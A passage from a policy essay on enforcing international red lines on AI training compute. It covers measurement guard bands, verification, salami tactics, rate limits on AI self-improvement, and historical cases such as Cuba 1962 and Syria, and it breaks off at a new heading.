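For the chance to fall to 5 percent, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the line. That is a factor of 2^1.645, or about 3.1, so the estimate can be no higher than 3.2 × 10²⁵. The space between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is a guard band, a margin below a limit that allows for measurement error.

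The width of the guard band depends heavily on how precise the estimate is. The next table applies the same calculation to two published error ranges, treating each as one standard deviation.

| Who makes the estimate | Typical error | Chance that an estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ hides a crossing | Highest estimate that leaves a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, within the EU's permitted margin | 30 percent | 9 percent | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
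| The agency in the example | Factor of 2 | 30 percent | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, from test scores | Factor of 2.2 | 33 percent | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is probably too pessimistic. The European Commission asks companies for estimates that they judge accurate to within 30 percent, and if that were a strict limit, an estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ would rule out a crossing. The last row is probably too optimistic for a secret project, because Epoch could test the models it was estimating. Epoch's satellite estimates of power are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, but the analyst still has to guess how hard the chips are running and how much of their time goes to one model.

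Because the same uncertainty applies above the line, the agency needs an estimate of at least 3.1 × 10²⁶ to be 95 percent sure that a run has crossed 10²⁶. Between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁶, almost a factor of ten, it can't be confident either way. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a developer would take about 17 months to pass through that range.

Moving the guard band reduces one of Arnold's two errors but increases the other. If the deterring state responded to every estimate above 3.2 × 10²⁵, it would miss few crossings, but a run at half the permitted size would trigger a response about 74 percent of the time. Waiting for an estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶ would make false alarms rare, but the state would then miss a run at twice the permitted size about 74 percent of the time. To reduce both errors, the state needs better information.

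A second independent estimate would raise the 5 percent limit only from 3.2 × 10²⁵ to about 4.5 × 10²⁵, if each estimate is off by a factor of two. The gain is often smaller in practice, because analysts who share assumptions about chips and utilization make correlated errors.

The flat prior is also questionable. Small runs are far more common than large ones, which makes a crossing less likely than the calculation suggests. A developing state that takes the line seriously may also stop just below it. An estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁶ fits a permitted run of 9 × 10²⁵ about as well as a forbidden run of 2 × 10²⁶, so the agency could decide the question based on its view of the other government's character.

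### What declarations and inspections would change

The easiest improvement would be to have companies declare how much computing they used. A company knows how many chips it ran and for how long, so an honest figure could shrink the guard band from a factor of three to about one and a half. The EU's notification is a useful model. In it, the company reports its estimated total to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. For a red line, the company should also list pre-training, synthetic data, later training and updates separately. Governments could then agree on these numbers even if they disagreed about the counting rule.

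A declaration doesn't help if the company lies, because a margin of error only allows for random errors. Inspectors would have to compare the declaration with chip logs, electricity records and what the staff say. They can do this with existing methods if the state developing the AI lets them in.

Records made by the chips would be harder to fake. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. This could also expose a split run, because a developer who began with partly trained weights would have to explain where they came from.

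Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that research on how states could verify compliance was early but promising, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. The newest work is still some way from use between rivals. The 2026 methods for recognizing training from power use still need either a probe near the chips or tests on real data, and they don't measure the total computing behind a model. Developers would also worry that any device close enough to read the weights could help someone steal them.

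Even perfect records of declared runs would not reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors can look for these by accounting for all of a site's computing time and asking about whatever is left over. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 29 days, or about 8 percent of a year, to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so a gap of that size in its records could hide one. A company with a million H100s could complete the same run in three days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chips' computing time over the year to rule out a single hidden run.

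## Answering salami tactics

A deterring state can measure its rival's computing well and still fail to enforce its red line if the rival expands in small steps. If the rival's largest cluster grows from 90,000 chips to 95,000 and then to 101,000, no single increase seems worth a fight.

### How a line wears away

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) was sure that a child invented salami tactics. Told to stay out of the water, the child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, which hardly counts as going in. The child then stands up, getting no wetter, and wades at the same depth. Next the child goes a little deeper and claims that the depth averages out. Soon the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

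These parents could have defined "in the water" better, but Schelling thought that most commitments are ambiguous in their details. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers cross its border. Nobody enforces a commitment below some level of offense, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is.

A rival can probe a red line with acts it can disown, such as stopping a convoy or sending a plane over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the act an accident or blames a local commander, so it can withdraw without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale and soon treats it as a right. A government could easily disown a training run that went over a limit by blaming an error in counting the computation or a last stage of training that ran long. Honest companies will sometimes go over the limit for these reasons and have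 to give the same explanations.

Probing works best where an activity grows gradually, because the rival can begin with a step too small to provoke anyone and enlarge it imperceptibly. Schelling compares such steps to straws, none of which breaks the camel's back by itself. When a sharp difference in kind separates a minor violation from a major one, the rival must eventually do something unmistakable.

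Salami tactics sometimes provoke the response they are meant to avoid. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba piece by piece, apparently without realizing that American patience had a limit, and the result was the missile crisis of 1962. Schelling suspected that the Korean War also began as an incident that its planners hoped was too small for Washington to answer. A vague threshold tempts a rival to take another step, but the rival can't tell which step will make the other side fight.

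### When it pays to let a step pass

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) models this as a game with two moves. A state first decides whether to leave things as they are or take a small step by fait accompli. The step has some drawback for the state but gains it influence, and may make further gains possible. Its rival then decides whether to accept the step or retaliate.

If the rival accepts, it loses the influence at stake, *i*, and expects some further loss, *x*, from later steps. If it retaliates, it pays a cost, *r*, and reverses the step with probability *v*. Failed retaliation leaves it with the same losses as accepting, so its expected loss from retaliating is *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*). Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

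*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

Suppose the deterring state loses 10 if it retaliates, and retaliation is certain to reverse a step, so *v* is 1. The developing state takes ten steps, and the deterring state loses 2 from each. If the deterring state judges each step on its own, it sets *x* at zero and lets every step pass, because it would lose more by retaliating than by accepting the step. By the end it has lost 20, twice what it would have lost by retaliating once.

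A deterring state that looks ahead may decide differently. It would lose another 18 if the other nine steps followed, so if the chance of that is *q*, its expected further loss is 18*q*. Retaliating at the first step is worthwhile if 2 + 18*q* is more than 10, so *q* must be above 4/9, or about 44 percent. This assumes that retaliation also stops the later steps.

Waiting for proof of the rival's plan is a poor solution, because each unanswered step leaves fewer to prevent. The table repeats the calculation for later steps, assuming that retaliation reverses only the latest one.

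| Step the rival has just taken | Steps that may follow | Chance of the rest above which retaliation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 57% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | Never pays; breaks even at 100% |

By the sixth step, the deterring state may have no doubt about its rival's plan and still have nothing to gain from resisting it. The example is artificial because it gives every step the same value. In AI, the last steps might matter far more than the first, so a late response could still be worthwhile.

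Unreliable retaliation changes the result even more. If it works only half the time, the deterring state saves at most half of 20 on average, which is no more than the 10 it loses by retaliating. It then has no reason to retaliate at the first step, even if it were certain that the other nine would follow. MIRI points out that developers can restart a sabotaged run from a saved copy, which is a reason to think *v* is low.

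### Five conditions, applied to AI

Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is hard to reverse, the state taking it would lose little by doing so, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the state expects more gains. He illustrates them with the American takeover of Florida from Spain in the 1810s and Russia's seizures of territory in Georgia and Ukraine in 2008 and 2014. He picked both cases because they fit the model's assumptions, so they show how it works but are a weak test of it.

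Spain could not risk retaliating because its empire was collapsing and a war with the United States would have ended it. The United States and China have much stronger armed forces than Spain had, but each would risk nuclear war by attacking the other. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the country may see an attack on it as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

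Whether a step in AI can be reversed depends on when the response comes. Missiles can destroy a data center, but they cannot destroy a trained model that its owner has copied elsewhere or knowledge of a better training method. A state that wanted to make its gains permanent would therefore hurry to train models on its new chips.

The steps are unusually cheap. President James Madison began his campaign in West Florida by sending one agent to encourage an uprising, and local rebels did most of the work. A data center costs billions of dollars, but its customers may cover the full cost. The developing state can therefore profit from the step even if it gains no advantage over its rival.

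A state using salami tactics tries to calm its rival's fear of further steps by making each step look legitimate or blaming someone else for it. When another of Madison's agents and a band of "Patriots" seized Amelia Island in 1812, Madison disowned the agent but told Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots give the territory back. Vladimir Putin at first described the soldiers in unmarked uniforms in Crimea as local self-defense groups. AI developers rarely need a cover story, because nearly every cluster has a business purpose, usually a real one. Doubts about the technology also calm a rival's fears. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that shares their doubts will see little reason to resist.

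The expectation of further gains may be even stronger in AI than it was in Florida. Madison could hope that taking Baton Rouge would help him take Mobile. A developer can use one model to help build the next, so each step may both enable and speed up the one after it.

A state may also take a step that it fully expects to be punished for, if the step is valuable and hard to reverse. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea this way. Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country over $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. A government that expects AI to make it dominant might accept heavy punishment too, and only a response that takes away its chips or models would stop it.

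### Growth that nobody planned

Maass defines salami tactics as deliberate acts against a rival, though they need not follow a plan made in advance. AI companies can produce the same pattern just by expanding to meet demand.

In a territorial dispute, the deterring state has to guess whether its rival wants more. In computing, it can be almost sure that further steps will follow, because training runs have grown so fast. The chance is then far above 4 in 9, so by the logic of the example the state should retaliate at once. But the same reasoning would justify retaliating against almost any large data center. The uncertain number is the loss from each step, which the example sets at 2. If a new site only runs chatbots, the loss may be zero, and the two governments will argue about harm instead of intentions.

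The lack of a plan also makes the threat harder to obey. Delaney notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. A president who wanted to reassure Beijing would have to restrain all of them, including those that see their expansion as merely keeping up.

Delaney lists salami tactics among the reasons to doubt that China would ever attack American AI projects. The United States could increase its installed computing and the size of its training runs so gradually that China would never see a break in the trend that called for action. Like Abecassis, Delaney doubts that recursive self-improvement would have a clear start.

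Delaney counters that a threat can deter without a clear line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Delaney adds that China could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show where its limits were. Weighing these and other considerations, Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.

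The comparison with jets is less useful than it seems, because a pilot knows where the border is and is unsure only about the response. A company adding chips doesn't know where the red line is or what response crossing it would bring, and its managers may not know that a foreign government has one in mind.

### Russia's lines and Western arms

The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to tell afterward whether a red line failed. Russia has repeatedly hinted at nuclear war if the West crossed certain limits, most of them vague. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons in stages, eventually including tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range American missiles.

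By September 2024, some Western commentators and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had concluded that Russia's red lines were empty and that Washington could do almost anything without fear of escalation. DePetris (2024) disagreed in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*. President Biden was then considering whether to let Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and DePetris thought it irresponsible to assume that the risk had disappeared because earlier steps had gone unpunished. Biden allowed some of these strikes that November. Russia loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack a NATO country in response.

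In *Fifty shades of red*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Sinovets (2023) argued that Russia's red lines worked because their ambiguous wording spread fear of nuclear war, which had a deterrent and therefore de-escalatory effect. On this reading, the slow pace of the deliveries is evidence of deterrence, since Western governments might have sent the same weapons much sooner without Russia's threats.

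Both sides of the dispute can explain the same record. Each new weapon that Western governments sent to Ukraine differed from earlier ones mostly in degree, such as in range or power. They did not send their own armies to fight, which would have been a difference in kind, as it was for the United States in Indochina. This fits Schelling's theory well, but it does not prove that Russia's threats held those governments back. They had other reasons to stay out, including opposition from their own voters.

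A state that drew a line on computing would have the same trouble judging whether its threat had worked. If its rival's clusters grew more slowly than forecast, the cause might be the threat or a shortage of chips or money. If the clusters kept growing, the state could not know how much faster they would have grown without the threat.

### Adding the steps together

The most direct remedy is to judge the steps by their total, whatever the size of each one. In the example, suppose one response could undo all the steps so far, as an attack might destroy a campus that a company had built hall by hall. After six steps, the deterring state's total loss would be 12, so a response that made it lose 10 would be worthwhile even if the state expected no more steps.

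A cumulative limit needs an agreed starting date and a record of everything added since. Without an agreed date, the developing state can argue that last year's growth is part of the status quo and that only this month's growth counts. The limit also needs a rule for what the deterring state will do if it can no longer keep the record, such as treating the exclusion of inspectors as a breach.

The step that crosses the limit will still be small. The state developing AI can ask why its 100,001st chip justifies a crisis, and the answer is that it adds to the 100,000 before it. Allies may find that answer hard to accept unless the limit was public well before anyone reached it.

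### Moving the line earlier

Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, his term for making a rival do something. To deter, a state sets out its threat and waits, and the rival can comply by doing nothing. To compel, it usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the rival gives way. It also has to set a deadline and say how much it wants, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far.

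A fait accompli forces the deterring state to compel its rival to undo a step already taken. Once a cluster is running, the state has to demand that the owner shut it down, or remove some of the chips, by a certain date. Drawing the line at an earlier stage, such as the start of construction or chip manufacture, keeps the demand simple and leaves time to discuss it. Maass also recommends preventing irreversible steps by spotting them quickly and lengthening the time a rival needs to secure its gains.

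This works only if the early step is visible and hard to take gradually. Its weakness is the inequality above. An earlier step does less immediate harm, so the case for responding rests almost entirely on a forecast of what will follow. The rival and its allies may not believe the forecast, or that anyone would fight over it. The developing state can also approach the earlier line in small steps, although the deterring state would then have more time to recover from a mistake.

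### Limiting the speed

A limit on the rate of growth allows the developing state to expand its AI computing, but not by more than a given amount in a given time. Companies would have less reason to resist this than a fixed cap, because they could keep expanding.

American proposals of this kind are recent and domestic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors.

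Amodei sees self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, they build their own successors without human help or understanding. He suggests drawing a line between these extremes with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, which could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

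In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time such rules would gain. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

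In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver ought to stop, but Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would prefer longer ones, along with caps on the computing that companies use for AI research.

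The waiting period is itself vulnerable to salami tactics. It applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimate for the longer period generously assumes that every incremental improvement would count.

Congress is considering a broader power. On November 19, three members of the House published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures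 would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December. If it becomes law, officials will have to decide how to measure that growth, and other governments could copy their method.

A deterring state would have to measure growth from abroad, which takes two estimates instead of one. Suppose its agency's estimates of a rival's computing are typically off by a factor of two, and the errors in different years are unrelated. Its estimate of growth between two years would then typically be off by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. If the rival's computing really doubled, there would be about a two-thirds chance that the agency's estimate fell between a 25% decrease and a fivefold increase. Using the same method each year would make the growth estimate more accurate, because an error that appeared in both years' estimates would cancel out.

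Even a rate limit that everyone obeys only delays a buildup of computing. A state that doubles its computing every year still reaches ten times its starting level in three years and four months. The delay helps if governments use it to make AI safer or negotiate a better agreement. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, more than the American lead over China would allow without an international agreement.

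### Smaller and cheaper responses

The deterring state can instead keep the same line and make its response less damaging to itself. If retaliation in the example meant a loss of 3 instead of 10 and still reversed the step, it would be worthwhile at the first step as long as the chance of the other nine following was above 1 in 18. If retaliation worked only half the time, that chance would still only need to be above 2 in 9.

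Maass therefore advises governments to prepare a range of responses besides war, such as economic sanctions, cyberattacks and countermoves elsewhere. Schelling gives an example of an undramatic response that worked. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman responded without force. He stopped further supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, until it withdrew.

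The United States has similar leverage over any AI program that needs American chips, but loses it as the program finds other suppliers. China has less to withhold from American developers, apart from some raw materials they need. Both countries can use cyberattacks, which Delaney describes as already normal between states, unlike missile strikes on civilian AI projects.

Even a small response is not worth making if it is too unlikely to reverse the rival's step. If responding meant a loss of 3 but had only a 10 percent chance of reversing the step, it would prevent an expected loss of at most 2. The rival may also come to treat the penalty as a running cost, as Russia did with sanctions over Crimea. It can also respond in kind, so a deterring state that begins with small cyberattacks has to expect small cyberattacks on its own data centers.

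### Enforcing at random

Schelling's last suggestion was for governments that cannot get a reputation for always enforcing their commitments, because the details are too ambiguous. They may benefit from being known as "occasionally unreasonable". He compared this to placing a booby trap at random when a reliable tripwire is too hard to get. A rival that can't tell which small step will provoke a response has a reason to avoid all of them.

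A small chance of retaliation at each step is attractive arithmetically. If each of ten steps carries a 10 percent chance of retaliation, a rival that takes all ten has about a 65 percent chance of provoking it at least once. The deterring state would retaliate once on average, losing 10 units, compared with 100 if it answered every step.

The objections are serious when the response is force against data centers. A government that had ignored nine expansions and bombed the tenth could hardly explain its choice, even to its friends. The developing state might also conclude that stopping expansion would not protect it, since the next attack could come whatever the size of its data centers. It would then lose the assurance that makes a red line worth respecting. Failures are also common in large clusters, and a government that expected random sabotage could blame its rival for an ordinary breakdown.

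Unpredictability works better with milder measures. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns at random, and most people accept this because an honest taxpayer loses only some time. Two governments that agreed on inspections could choose sites and training runs at random and ask for a full account of each. A developer that split its work into small pieces would not know which piece it would have to explain.

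## How exact to be about the line and the response

Random enforcement leaves a rival unsure when a response will come. A government can also create uncertainty by being vague in its threat about the forbidden act, the response, or both.

| | Response stated | Response left open |
|---|---|---|
| Act exact | Kennedy, October 1962: a nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union | The NATO treaty: after an armed attack on one ally, each of the others takes the action it thinks necessary |
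| Act vague | American generals: a destructive enough cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation | Obama, 2012: "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria would "change my calculus" |

Threats as exact as Kennedy's are rare. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces Schelling's discussion of Kennedy's threat. Schelling thought carrying it out would have contradicted Kennedy's own policy of matching the response to the provocation, though he did not find the threat entirely incredible.

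### For and against an exact line

An exact line is harder to misread. Two-thirds of the territorial seizures that Altman counted fell in a gray area. That is better evidence than the two wars that popular accounts blame on the lack of an exact line, since historians have questioned both stories. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. In July 1990, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait, and he invaded eight days later, but Iraqi records suggest that he already considered the United States an enemy. An exact line also lets onlookers see for themselves that a rival has crossed it.

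But an exact line tells the rival how far it can safely go, and Iran accordingly stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also puts pressure on the government that drew it. Three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) warned in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, and Washington must then follow through or look weak. Public threats can also provoke the target to resist.

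They still didn't want to abandon red lines. They advised against imposing sanctions on Russia in advance, because a target's incentive to hold back comes from the difference between what happens if it complies and what happens if it doesn't. Likewise, if a deterring state sabotages data centers that are still below its line, their owners have less to lose by crossing it.

A government that threatens only "grave consequences" is under less pressure to act, because it can choose the consequences later. If it is vague about which actions cross the line, a rival will find it harder to stop just below the line, but the vagueness invites the rival to probe.

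### Can deterrence work without exact lines?

Many critics of MAIM focus on its lack of a clear trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an incoming missile is unmistakable. They see no equivalent in AI development, and they think Washington might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney later noted that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, counts clear thresholds for action among the first steps needed to make MAIM stable.

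Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence means shaping a rival's view of the risks, and that exact lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks are all ways to do it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite the law, which constrains people with words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

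They would therefore start with ambiguous lines and have governments explain, in detailed talks, how they would respond to specific developments. If the talks failed, an early, limited escalation would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

The power grid is a poor comparison for a training run. Millions of people notice a blackout at once, and no company causes one abroad in ordinary business. A rival knows not to attack the grid and is unsure only how much damage would bring a nuclear response. A training run does no visible damage and looks much like the one before it, and the rival has good commercial reasons to carry out as many as it can. It is also unclear why nobody has attacked the American grid. Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so such attacks are possible, but a government may see little point in blacking out the United States unless it is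 already at war.

The grid example also raises a problem for MAIM, because the vague American line around cyberattacks could cover the sabotage that MAIM relies on, especially sabotage of power plants. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same doctrine, from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China to hesitate before a cyberattack on an American AI project. If China acted on a vague line of its own, each government could believe that the other had crossed a line first.

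The comparison with law has a similar weakness. People can live with a vague word like "reasonable" because courts decide what it means, explain their decisions and usually follow earlier ones. Two rival states have no such court, and one might learn how the other interprets a vague line only when it suffers a cyberattack. Still, the American rule on cash deposits is a useful model, because it combines an exact sum with a broader ban on evasion. A limit on computing could do the same, as long as the deterring state used the ban to demand explanations and not to justify force.

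Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so even a credible threat might not deter it. This is a strong argument against a line that forbids nearly everything, and also an argument against a vague one, because a developer who doesn't know where the line is has to give up more to be safe. If the line is exact and well above the developer's current work, it can comply and keep most of its program.

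The RAND critics also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. Onlookers will accept this argument more readily if the rival has crossed a clearly defined line.

Two of the three critics have since looked for alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without slowing American progress. A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less need for a red line, although mutual restraint still requires some agreement on what each side will not do.

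### Clear demands and vague threats in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis involved eleven red lines. Declassified records show that governments often made a clear demand but left the consequences of defying it vague.

On September 4, 1962, President John F. Kennedy said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, and that if there were, "the gravest issues would arise". He did not specify a response, which left him free to choose a blockade, an airstrike, an invasion or a negotiation, and his advisers later spent days arguing over these options. The warning came too late to prevent the deployment, because the missiles were already on their way. The word "offensive" also left room for dispute, because the Soviet Union maintained that its weapons in Cuba were defensive.

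Kennedy's warning had also covered organized Soviet combat forces in Cuba. The Soviet Union sent about 41,000 troops, and many were still there when the crisis ended. The United States got the missiles out without enforcing every part of the warning.

The records also suggest that, contrary to common belief, a government doesn't always lose its credibility when it fails to punish a violation. Just after a breach, the violator doesn't know whether retaliation is coming and may fear it more than before. For a short time, the government can offer not to retaliate in exchange for a concession.

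On October 27, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the site that fired the missile, but Kennedy held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador about the pressure to return fire and asked for an answer the next day. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Khrushchev's son wrote that the shootdown played a large part in the decision, but Khrushchev put less emphasis on it in his own memoirs. The United States had also secretly promised to withdraw missiles from Turkey, so fear of retaliation was only one possible reason.

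Governments that threaten sanctions also seem to prefer being specific about the demand and less specific about the consequence. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a database that records how specific each threat and demand was. From 1971 to 2000, 74 percent of threats were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent about the consequence. Threats with specific demands also succeeded more often. That doesn't prove that the wording made the difference, since governments may be more specific when they want something small. Almost half of the cases in the full database are purely trade disputes.

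### The line in Syria

Obama's red line on chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war was vague about both what would cross it and how he would respond. *Red Lines for War* (2015) places it among the many that American presidents have drawn since the Second World War. On August 20, 2012, he told reporters that the line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not say how many weapons that meant, or what he would do if the line was crossed.

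The first gap was how large an attack had to be to count. By June 2013, the White House had concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale. It responded by promising the rebels more military support. On August 21, a much larger attack killed many people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and this one was clearly large enough.

The United States, Britain and France had tried to coordinate their warnings, but their response was visibly disorganized. Britain's Parliament voted against joining a strike, and France was ready to take part when Obama decided to ask Congress first. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, leave open whether American policy was wise, but they call its execution bungled and think it needlessly harmed relations with France.

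Congress never voted on a strike, because Russia and the United States reached a deal in September under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes. An American strike had seemed possible for a few weeks, and through the deal that threat achieved more than a limited strike could have. But Syrian forces used chlorine in later attacks and sarin again in 2017, after which President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base.

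Critics think Obama's restraint damaged American credibility far beyond Syria. When Russia moved into Crimea in 2014, Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy. But Russia had also sent troops into Georgia in 2008, four years before Obama drew the line. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by their rival's current power and interests, not by its past behavior. Other scholars think reputation matters more than Press does, and one case cannot settle the question. The damage to coordination between allies is easier to establish than any loss of credibility.

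### Experiments with an unknown threshold

Laboratory experiments can separate the two kinds of vagueness. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to contribute to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players announced nonbinding proposals and pledges before deciding how many chips to contribute.

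In some games, after the players had contributed, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both.

| Uncertain element | Average contribution by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

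Uncertainty about the loss did not hurt cooperation. But when the threshold was uncertain, players proposed larger totals and contributed about half as much, and most broke their pledges.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, and the group is about to contribute enough to be safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a gain of €0.95, but raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Holding back therefore pays if *w* is more than about 15.8, because 15/*w* is then less than 0.95.

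| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results and appear to come from the same games. The three rows between them support the prediction. At 145–155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, but no group avoided it at 140–160.

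In the experiments in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did especially badly when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was, and early signals of willingness to contribute helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, however, cites experimental evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

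### From shared dangers to rivals

The players in these games faced a common danger and were tempted to let others pay to avoid it. A state developing AI can respect a red line by itself, so it has nobody to free ride on. The games also used a spinning wheel in place of a government, which can bluff, negotiate or start a war. They fit best where two governments both fear losing control of AI and each hopes the other will do most of the slowing down.

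The arithmetic applies to AI computing better than the setting does. Suppose a state must choose the size of a site in advance. It gains 1 from every extra 10,000 chips, has no use for more than 250,000, and loses 16 if its rival responds. If the line is at exactly 150,000 chips, the state stops there, because adding the other 100,000 would gain it only 10 and lose it 16.

Now suppose the line could be anywhere from 50,000 to 250,000 chips, with every point equally likely. Each extra 10,000 chips adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a response and 0.8 to the expected loss, so the state builds all 250,000. If the range were only 100,000 to 200,000, each extra 10,000 would add 1.6 to the expected loss, and the state would stop at 100,000. A slightly vague line therefore deters more than an exact one in the middle of the range, but a very vague line deters less. A state that expands gradually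 might react differently, because it could take each unanswered step as a sign that there is no line.

Measurement errors can make even an exact threshold vague. A developer whose run is just below the line can't know whether a foreign agency will estimate it to be above.

The finding about uncertain losses is harder to apply. In the experiment, the loss was always at least €10, whereas a government that threatens unspecified consequences may do nothing. Being vague about the response probably works only if the rival is sure there will be a response.

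### Wording a line on computing

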